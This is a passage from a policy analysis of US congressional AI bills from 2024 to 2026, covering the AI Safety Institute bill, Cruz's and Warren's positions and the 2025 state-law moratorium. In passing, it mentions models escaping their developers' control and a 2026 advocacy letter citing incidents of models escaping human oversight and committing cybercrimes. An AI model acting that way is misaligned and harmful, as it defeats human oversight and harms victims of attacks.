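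The institute would have developed ways to evaluate AI systems, including "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would also have run a program with the Energy Department to test general-purpose models that developers volunteered. The bill gave priority to testing for dangerous uses, such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and this testing would have taken place in classified facilities if necessary.

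None of this was mandatory for companies. The April text gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and the testing program could not force anyone to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information. To promote growth, the bill also included prize competitions, public datasets and a study of federal rules that hold back AI. It would have directed the government to seek an alliance with like-minded countries on AI standards, and the committee's later version excluded China until it met its trade commitments.

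The sponsors left out dedicated funding. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House's AI task force, told NOTUS that without more money the effort was "just noise". That seems too harsh, since permanent legal status would have made it easier to recruit staff and plan research. But a testing office with $10 million could hardly have kept up with the companies it was testing.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

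A second bill before the committee, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, did contain duties for companies. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced it in November 2023 with three co-sponsors from each party. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, and he and Klobuchar negotiated over AI again in 2026.

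Their original text sorted AI systems by use. Companies deploying "high-impact" systems, those built to make decisions about people's access to things like housing, jobs or credit, would have to file transparency reports. For "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, the text required risk assessments and set up a certification process. According to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, the version the committee approved would have NIST recommend safeguards for high-impact systems to federal agencies and would require companies deploying critical-impact AI to carry out detailed risk assessments.

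A frontier model would therefore have come under the bill's strictest rules only when someone used it for one of the listed purposes. A chatbot that could help a user make a weapon would not have qualified for that reason alone. Still, the bill was rare in having a Republican lead sponsor and imposing real obligations. In *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), Thune said he wanted "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers and limit government intervention. National Review reported that in 2025 he pointed back to the bill while defending the moratorium on state AI laws.

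### The markup of July 31, 2024

The committee had planned to take up the institute bill in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper (2024). Further delays followed. By late July Cruz had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, and an industry source told Axios (2024) that the amendments could take up hours of the other senators' time.

In one of them, Cruz proposed to replace the institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on the regulations in Biden's executive order, the White House's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights" (a set of non-binding principles) and any similar document. Congress would also have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. This moratorium was aimed at federal agencies, while the 2025 one, also ten years long, was aimed at the states.

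Accounts of what happened to this amendment are hard to reconcile. Axios (2024) wrote in December that no other senator had supported it. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) describes a 14–12 party-line vote against a Cruz amendment to rescind Biden's AI order. These may have been separate proposals. If the bill's Republican sponsors joined the party-line vote, they voted to rescind the order while still backing the institute, so they evidently saw the two as separable.

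Cruz's other amendments had mixed results, as Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) and Communications Daily report.

| Cruz's proposal | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescind Biden's executive order on AI | Institute bill | Failed, 14–12 |
| Require both chambers to approve international AI agreements | Institute bill | Failed, with Young the only Republican against |
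| Remove environmental impact assessments | Institute bill | Failed |
| Stop agencies from promoting certain ideas about race, sex and equity through AI policy | Institute bill | Passed |
| Keep people with ties to big technology companies out of AI policymaking | Institute bill | Passed |
| Narrow the covered uses to areas such as critical infrastructure and national security | Thune–Klobuchar bill | Failed |

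The committee then approved the institute bill by voice vote, so nobody recorded who opposed it. The Thune–Klobuchar bill passed the same way, as did the VET AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for independent auditors of AI systems. The CREATE AI Act, the bill on shared computing power for researchers, passed 19 to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record (2024). Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) noted that the August recess and the election left little time for the full Senate to pass any of them.

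### Clinton's internet and Biden's order

Cruz had set out his case in *Biden and AI* (March 2024), a Wall Street Journal article written with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. They contrasted Biden's AI policy with Bill Clinton's policy on the early internet. Clinton's administration had decided in 1997 that the private sector should lead and that government should "do no harm", and Cruz and Gramm credited this restraint with the boom that followed. They argued that Biden was imposing "command-and-control" regulation, with impact assessments like the environmental reviews that delay chip factories.

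Cruz and Gramm overstated how much Biden's order controlled private companies. Most of its assessment requirements concerned the government's own use of AI, and developers mainly had to report on the training and testing of models above 10^26 training operations. Cruz and Gramm had a better argument about the legal basis for those reports. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that they said Congress had designed for temporary emergencies, and they found it frightening that a president could use it to intervene in AI permanently. But this is a reason for Congress to write its own AI law, and the institute bill was an attempt to do that for one part of Biden's policy.

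At a hearing on July 11, Cruz said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that America's had since grown to be nearly 50 percent larger than Europe's. He attributed much of the gap to regulation. His remarks appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*.

Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, gives the argument some weight but disputes the history. Washington regulated parts of the early internet through a children's privacy law and an antitrust case against Microsoft. Most of the EU's major technology rules came after American companies had become dominant, so they can't explain how those companies got ahead. Kraus thinks Cruz has a stronger point where Europe lacks common rules and a business must deal with 27 national regimes. Cruz later used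 a similar argument against state AI laws, though in his July speech he complained of a "patchwork" only when discussing data privacy.

The comparison also fits the institute bill poorly. Clinton's approach left much to industry, and the April text directed the institute to work with independent standards bodies on voluntary standards. Cantwell made a similar point at the markup, saying that government standard-setting, done with the private sector, was the main reason America led in innovation.

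### Regulatory capture and "speech police"

In his opening statement at the markup, Cruz also accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the dangers of their own products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the new bureaucracy that protected them from competitors. He called this regulatory capture in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said Congress should pass only "incremental and targeted" laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the committee approved the same day.

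The companies' support for the bill gave the charge of capture some plausibility. Two days before the markup, more than 45 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and ITI, a technology trade association, led the letter. In a passage the committee quoted, the signatories warned that without such a body the United States "risks ceding leadership to other countries" in AI metrics and standards. The April text also gave anyone concerned about capture reason to worry, because it allowed the institute's director to accept gifts from private sources, subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and did not exclude AI companies.

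Voluntary tests, however, are a weak way to keep out competitors, because a startup could have ignored the institute without breaking any law. Cruz answered that the government's best practices were only "supposedly" optional, and he had a point. A regulator can turn voluntary guidance into a requirement, and a court can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Colorado did something similar in May 2024, when its AI law gave companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The bill's ban on new enforcement powers for NIST would not have stopped other agencies or states from giving its guidance legal weight.

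Cruz also feared that federal officials would use AI safety to control speech. At the July 11 hearing, he said regulators' talk of stopping "bias" or "misinformation" was code for "speech police". At the markup he cited NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation and bias among the risks, and said the bill would write "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law, MeriTalk reported. Under the April text, the testing program would indeed have examined models for bias. The committee accepted his amendment on race, sex and equity, which partly met his objection, but he still opposed the bill.

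Young, the lead Republican sponsor, answered that voluntary standards would help AI companies innovate while accounting for potential risks. Blackburn stressed the study of regulatory barriers and said the bill would make sure government "helps, rather than hinders" progress. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The two Republicans shared Cruz's aim of beating China but disagreed with him about whether a federal testing office would help.

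### The letter to the Attorney General

At the markup, Cruz warned that officials could use international agreements to "backdoor" European rules into American policy. Cantwell replied that the agreements were non-binding and promoted American interests abroad. Cruz's objection later grew into an accusation of foreign influence. On November 21, 2024, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about a San Francisco conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, hosted by Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit.

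In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires anyone doing political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to disclose it. He noted that GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at one of Schumer's forums and lobbied in Washington. It also belonged to the consortium of outside organisations that helped the American institute develop its guidelines. Cruz asked the Justice Department for its records on GovAI by December 12. GovAI told Reuters that it was aware of the request.

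Cruz gave better evidence that GovAI did political work than that it was under foreign control. Under the passages of the law he quoted, an agent is someone who acts at a foreign principal's request or direction, or whose work the principal largely finances or controls. He showed that GovAI had mostly foreign directors, worked with the British institute on research and hosted a conference with it, but this does not establish that the British government directed GovAI's lobbying in Washington. At one point he called GovAI the "principal of a foreign agent", although it is the agent who must register.

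Cruz also wrote that people worried about AI safety define the risks as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, which were among the institute bill's testing priorities and the focus of the Romney group's plan. The letter is better evidence of Cruz's view of AI safety as a European project to control speech than of any violation by GovAI.

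### The year-end attempt

By autumn the bill's supporters were counting on attaching it to the defence bill or another measure that Congress had to pass. In October, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) wrote to Congress asking it to put the institute into law before the end of the year. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, had a similar bill that left the word "safety" out of the institute's name. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills. After the election, Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would advance.

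Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were meanwhile working on a package of AI bills to attach to must-pass legislation. The defence bill that negotiators released on December 7 did not include the package (Axios, 2024). The AI provisions in the final text dealt with military pilot projects and an AI security center at the National Security Agency. Mintz (2024) observed that they did little to regulate the use of AI.

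Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He had an obvious interest in blaming the other party. Axios more narrowly attributed the failure of several AI measures to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who regarded the bills as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach.

A few senators could do this because negotiators usually add another committee's measure to the defence bill only if that committee's leaders in both parties accept it. Cruz was the senior Republican on Commerce. He could also have blocked unanimous consent for the measure as a standalone bill. It had four Republican sponsors after Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Rounds joined it, but even with every Democratic vote it would have been five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Republicans also had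 little reason to hurry, since they would control the Senate in January and Cruz would chair the committee.

Cantwell reported the bill to the full Senate on December 18, more than four months after the markup and on the same day Congress passed the defence bill. The institute bill lapsed on January 3. Young had already promised to try again and offered to "call it something else" if that would help. He said nobody had ever made a substantive objection to the bill, although Cruz had made several. Most of Cruz's objections concerned Biden's order and what the institute might become more than the powers the bill would have given it.

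### From AISI to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week, in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), the new name reflected the administration's shift from AI safety toward rapid growth, and the center was to be the industry's main contact for testing and joint research. A Republican administration had kept the office that Cruz called radical, much as the bill's Republican sponsors had wanted, but could still close or redirect it without Congress's approval.

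Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced their bill in February 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, it now authorised the institute under its new name, CAISI. This time Cruz would decide whether the bill got a markup.

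## Warren's approach: existing law, competition and a new regulator

Warren and Cruz agree that the largest AI companies try to shape the rules in their own favor, but she concluded that Washington should do more, while he concluded it should do less. She treats frontier AI mainly as a problem of corporate power, and her remedies are existing law, competition policy and a permanent regulator for big technology companies. Hawley is about as hostile to those companies, but he has more faith in lawsuits. He has also sponsored rules specifically for AI models, which Warren does not appear to have done.

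Her opening statement at a Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, gives a fair idea of her priorities. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she warned of rising electricity prices and lost jobs, and said AI companies' debts could set off another crash like the one in 2008. She proposed taxing AI to pay for education and apprenticeships, and attacked the chipmaker Nvidia for seeking to sell advanced chips to China. She did not discuss the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

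### The commission bill of 2023

On July 27, 2023, six weeks before the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, Warren and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The 158-page bill would have created a federal commission to regulate digital platforms on matters including competition, privacy and national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would have shared enforcement of the law, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Warren's office.

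The bill's most unusual part was an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. A company's dominance would have depended on its annual sales and its monthly users in the United States, the Milken Institute notes. A dominant company would have had to meet the bill's requirements to get and keep a licence. One that repeatedly broke the law would have risked losing its licence to operate, according to Senator Graham's office.

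Warren and Graham would have licensed companies by size, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal and Romney proposals based licences on what a model could do or how much computing power was used to train it. Under Warren and Graham's approach, Google would have needed a licence regardless of its work in AI, but a small laboratory with a more dangerous model would not. OpenAI was hard to classify in 2023 because ChatGPT had many users but the company's sales were far smaller than Google's, and lawyers could have disputed whether a chatbot was a platform.

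The bill would therefore have reached frontier AI mostly where a giant platform built or sold it. Still, a permanent commission had an advantage, because it could write new rules as the technology changed without waiting for Congress. The threat to revoke a licence was probably less useful than it sounds, since closing Google or Amazon would hurt millions of customers and small businesses and a regulator would hesitate to do it. The bill never came to a floor vote and lapsed in January 2025.

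### The 2024 letter to OpenAI

On August 8, 2024, Warren and Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI put profit before safety and kept its employees quiet. They wanted to find out whether Congress needed to step in (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI had required departing employees to give up the right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. The company dropped the requirement in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's secrecy agreements broke federal law.

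Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to tell them by August 22 how many reports had come in through its anonymous hotline, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone for using the hotline. They also requested an account of every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a chart showing who could veto a release. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, and an employee had warned that OpenAI rushed the safety work on a later model, GPT-4o.

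The last group of questions, about Altman's own investments, is the most typical of Warren. Altman held a 7.6 percent stake in Reddit, which rose in value by $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal to train on Reddit's content. He had also invested more than $1 million in a chip startup from which OpenAI later planned to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such deals could give him a reason to release products quickly regardless of safety. They asked whether OpenAI had required him to sell any holdings or stay out of any decisions.

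OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had already addressed some of the same issues in a July 31 letter to five other senators, which described the hotline, a ban on retaliation and the end of the non-disparagement terms. Warren and Trahan had read that letter and asked for the documents and numbers behind it. They also asked whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or stop a release. The institute had no such power. A senator's letter has no legal force either, so OpenAI could ignore the harder questions with little consequence.

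### Competition in defence contracts

Warren has had more success finding Republican partners for bills on government purchasing. On December 5, 2024, she and Eric Schmitt, Hawley's fellow Missouri Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. The bill lapsed within a month, and they reintroduced it on May 15, 2025, with House sponsors from both parties, according to *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), published by Warren's office.

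The bill would set rules for how the Pentagon buys cloud computing, data infrastructure and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. According to a summary from Senator Warren's office (2025), the Pentagon had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and had requested another $1.8 billion for AI programs in fiscal year 2025. Warren and Schmitt wanted the Pentagon to avoid contract terms that would make changing suppliers difficult or expensive.

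This could help with safety, because if the Pentagon can easily change suppliers, it can drop a model that proves unreliable. But the bill is about competition, and a second supplier's model may be just as dangerous as the first.

### Warren's record on preemption

Warren has consistently opposed overriding state AI laws. According to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2025), she and fellow Massachusetts senator Ed Markey argued in June 2025 that the House's ten-year moratorium broke the Senate's budget rules because it had nothing to do with spending. The objection failed once the Senate's drafters had tied the moratorium to broadband money. Warren was one of the 99 senators who then voted to remove it.

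When Republicans considered putting a moratorium into the defence bill that November, Markey and Warren (2025) urged their Democratic colleagues to oppose any version of the bill that contained one. They said Democrats had direct control over the outcome, which was right because the bill could not pass without some Democratic votes. The state protections they listed as at risk included measures on children's safety, deepfakes, electricity prices and algorithmic discrimination. They did not mention catastrophic risk, although California had enacted SB 53 two months earlier.

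Warren gave her main reason for opposing preemption in a July 2026 letter with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat in the House. They wrote that without federal AI legislation, preemption "would leave Big Tech unregulated" (Representative Schakowsky's office, 2026). The argument is strong against a moratorium but weaker against a federal law that sets strong safety rules and limits how strict state rules can be. Warren does not appear to have said what federal standard, if any, would justify that limit.

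### The charge about trade deals

The July letter was mainly about trade. Warren and Schakowsky accused technology lobbyists of trying to use a review of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) to escape regulation. They wrote that the agreement already stops governments from requiring companies to share source code outside open investigations, and that lobbyists now wanted to extend this secrecy to information about the workings of model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

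The two lawmakers asked the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, whether officials had discussed such clauses with the industry, and whether anyone had promised the clauses in return for donations to President Trump's projects. They also asked the administration to commit not to sign trade agreements that preempt federal, state or local regulation of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*, describes the letter as part of a campaign lasting more than a year and cites clauses in other recent trade deals that bar partners from discriminating against American digital services.

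Warren and Schakowsky only asked whether there was a bargain over donations and offered no evidence of one. Their account of what the lobbyists wanted relied largely on Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against these clauses.

They also made the existing rule sound broader than it is. The USMCA protects source code only if it belongs to a company from another member country, so it does not directly stop California from inspecting an American developer's code. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to hand over source code. The clause matters more for Canada and Mexico if they want to inspect American models. A new clause on weights could also restrict American regulators, depending on its wording.

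### A joint letter with Hawley

Warren and Hawley had both attacked Schumer's closed forum in 2023. In March 2026 they jointly asked the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, to make data centers and other large electricity users report each year how much they use and what they pay. They also wanted separate figures for AI servers and ordinary cloud computing, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Warren's office.

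Seven technology companies had signed a pledge that month to supply or buy the new power they needed, and nobody could check whether they kept it without such data. The senators argued that a 1974 law already let the agency demand the data. This is the most practical form of Warren's approach, because a willing agency could act without a vote in Congress. But the letter did not address the safety of frontier models, and the two senators do not appear to have sponsored a bill on that subject together.

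### How far existing law reaches

On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Warren (2026) wrote on Substack, "Frontier AI models are not exempt from the laws already on the books." She added that Congress should do more to protect people. She named no law or bill and does not appear to have published an accompanying proposal or letter.

She is right that AI has no general exemption. Whether the existing laws deal with the main dangers of frontier models is another matter.

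Consumer law works best against broken promises and harm to customers. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, so a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may be breaking the law. It can also act against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to hurt themselves could well meet that test. The law is poorly suited to cases where a customer wants help with a weapon and the victims are strangers, or where a model escapes control inside the company before it has any customers. The law also doesn't impose a general duty to test frontier models or report incidents.

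Antitrust law can stop a merger or an exclusive contract that would give one company control of the market, but it doesn't set rules for how the remaining companies test their models. More competition might make safety worse if each developer fears that a rival will release first. And an agreement among competitors to hold back a dangerous model could itself break antitrust law.

Liability law could cover more of the catastrophic risks, but only after the damage is done. A cyberattack victim would have to show that the developer was careless and that the model contributed to the harm. Trahan seems to find the current law inadequate, since in October 2026 she proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Criminal law has a similar gap because the main federal hacking offences require intent.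 If a model broke into a computer without anyone telling it to, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

Warren's own comparison supports going beyond existing law. In the Substack note, she wrote that the country doesn't let companies dump chemicals in the water and hope nobody gets hurt. Congress dealt with water pollution by passing a dedicated law, the Clean Water Act, which requires factories to get a permit before discharging pollutants into a river. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would be something like the Romney group's licence.

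Groups that want dedicated safety rules make much the same point. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They agreed with Warren on preemption and asked for a federal floor.

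Advocates of lighter regulation object to the overlap. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must be unified and must preempt state law, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The paper addresses Cantwell's plan, but its criticism applies at least as strongly to Warren's approach. A large platform could answer to her commission, the FTC, the Justice Department and fifty state attorneys general at once. Overlap is useful when one enforcer fails to act, and Warren thinks the federal ones have failed. At the June hearing she accused a "corrupt Trump Administration" of giving the technology giants whatever they want. If she is right, state officials are the most likely to enforce the existing laws, which helps explain why she defends their powers so firmly.

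Opponents can also use Warren's premise that existing law already covers AI to argue that Congress may not need a new regulator. The R Street Institute made the same point about existing law in opposing the Hawley–Blumenthal plan. To answer this argument, Warren would have to say which dangers current laws miss and what Congress should do about each, and her note did neither.

### Her influence on the bills

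Warren has had little visible influence on the frontier AI bills. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) surveyed the party's main proposals that October, including Cantwell's, and listed none from Warren. It did list two from Trahan, the liability plan and a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte that many Democrats rejected because it would preempt state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September included a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Warren might welcome the first two, but nothing in the public record shows that she added them.

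Her opposition to preemption probably had more effect, though it is hard to separate from everyone else's. The moratorium lost so heavily that her vote did not change the result. The November letter may have helped keep Democrats united.

Warren has a stronger position on chips and finance, which fall under the Banking Committee. By June 2026 she was backing three bipartisan bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, with Republican partners including Jim Banks of Indiana and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. She and Blumenthal had also introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which would require the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to collect data on how companies finance AI development. At the June hearing she asked the committee's chair, Tim Scott, to mark up the chip bills that month, and he replied by asking whether she was yielding the rest of her time.

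## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In July 2024, Cruz's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on federal AI rules did not advance in the Commerce Committee. Less than a year later, he chaired the committee and was promoting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with support from the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, with Cruz voting for removal.

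AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state* traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed it in 2024. Cruz suggested it at a hearing in May 2025, according to Virginia Business, and House Republicans put it into the reconciliation bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The text then went through five main versions in about six weeks.

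| Version | Length | States bound | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Disputed: all states, or those with broadband money | Criminal exemption dropped |
| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | Disputed, though Cruz called it voluntary | "Tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection |
| Senate, late June | 10 years | Those that took part of a new $500 million | Same |
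| Cruz–Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | Same | Child safety and performers' likenesses, subject to a burden test |

### The House ban

The House passed its bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted by DLA Piper). TCAI's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that the ban was in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. States could not avoid the ban by refusing the money, because none of it was for them.

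Shortly before the vote, House Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", which excluded very little because almost every commercial AI product crosses state lines. They also exempted any law that carries a criminal penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone for making AI-generated images of child abuse. But the exemption would not have covered California's SB 53, which relies on civil penalties.

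Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained on the Senate floor on June 3 that the House had banned state regulation without proposing its own plan for the risks (Merkley, 2025, *AI Civil Rights Act*, Congressional Record). Many opponents in both parties made the same objection. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gave probably the best answer when he said the moratorium "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*).

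Rinehart's argument works only if Congress uses the pause to write a law, and nothing in the bill required it to. The moratorium might even have made a federal law less likely. Companies wanted one largely to be rid of differing state rules, and the moratorium would have given them that without imposing federal rules in return.

### The dispute over the broadband money

The House's flat ban had little chance of surviving the Byrd rule, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) explained that the Commerce Committee's text of June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the BEAD broadband program and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify. Although the pause was meant to apply only to states that took the money, the Center for American Progress read the clause as a direct ban on every state.

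The text also seemed to put at risk the $42.45 billion in broadband grants that the Commerce Department had already legally committed to the states. Under the June 5 version, the department could take back ("deobligate") a state's grant if the state did not comply with the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Democrats on the committee asked Cruz to hold a markup in a June 11 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), but the text went to the floor without one.

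Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, still had to review Cruz's version of the moratorium. She can hear arguments from both parties before giving her advice. On June 21 she advised that the measure complied with the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called this a surprise.

Four days later Cruz published a revised text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". His committee said it was voluntary and would bind only states that chose to take money from the new $500 million. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that the text "continues to hold $42 billion in BEAD funding hostage", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, met both senators that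 evening. The next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough wanted the moratorium rewritten, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*.

On June 27 Senate Democrats announced MacDonough's final advice that the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) noted that the text would have to state this clearly. Cruz declared the issue settled.

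#### Who was right?

Cantwell explained her reading of the June 25 text in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as an example. The Commerce Department had obligated $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the network. Cantwell argued that the new conditions also applied when the state passed the money on, so Utah would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws before spending its old grant, even if it never requested any of the new money. Cruz's office answered that the department had already obligated all the old funds, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million.

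Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued in *The AI moratorium* (Bullock, 2025) that the earlier text let the department take back a state's whole broadband grant. By his account, the late-June rewrite limited this power to states that had accepted some of the new money, so any state could now clearly opt out. But a state that accepted new money and then enforced an AI law could still lose its old grant too.

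This was a poor bargain for the states. The bill set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts, which left $475 million for the states. If the department had divided that in the same proportions as the old money, Utah would have received about $3.5 million and put $317 million at risk.

Cantwell was therefore right about the earlier drafts, and by the end of June Cruz was right that states had a choice. Cantwell still objected that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money, while Cruz's office said she was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The moratorium's text did not expressly give Lutnick this power, but her worry was reasonable because states needed his department's approval before they could spend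 their grants, and he publicly supported the moratorium.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), Bullock and his colleague Mackenzie Arnold also argued that the moratorium broke the Byrd rule because companies could probably enforce it themselves. If a state took the money and then sued an AI company under its own AI law, the company could cite the moratorium as a defence. It could also go to federal court before the state sued. Courts had let airlines do this under a similarly worded law that bars states from regulating air fares. Arnold and Bullock thought that a promise by the state could be a condition of a grant, but a right for outside companies to sue could not. MacDonough does not appear to have ruled on the point.

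The changes that got the moratorium past the parliamentarian also made it much less useful to its supporters. By late June, California and New York could turn down the money and go on regulating, as Bullock pointed out, even though Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, told his followers on X that the moratorium "stops blue states like California and New York". The pressure fell on poorer, more rural states, many of which had Republican senators and some of which had their own AI laws.

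### The Republican holdouts

Cruz's main objection was to the reach of large states. He wrote that one state should not have "the power to set AI rules for the entire country" and that Congress should prevent an unworkable patchwork, according to MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill with state AI* (2025). A company that sells one model nationwide may well find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, in which case California's legislators would in effect set the rules for AI used in Texas. Lutnick went further and wrongly said that the bill created "a single national standard for AI", when it contained no federal standard.

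If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, only four Republicans would need to join them, Axios calculated. By late June, The Texas Tribune counted four Republicans among Cruz's firmest opponents on the issue: Blackburn, Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Johnson told The Hill that he opposed the provision. Paul told The Texas Tribune that he would support an amendment to remove it. Blackburn wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, to object, and Hawley signed her letter.

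Hawley was ready to offer the amendment himself. On the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, he promised that if the moratorium stayed in, "we'll come back with another bill on the floor". Cruz, who supported the moratorium, had blocked Hawley's bill to open AI companies to more lawsuits under state law eighteen months earlier.

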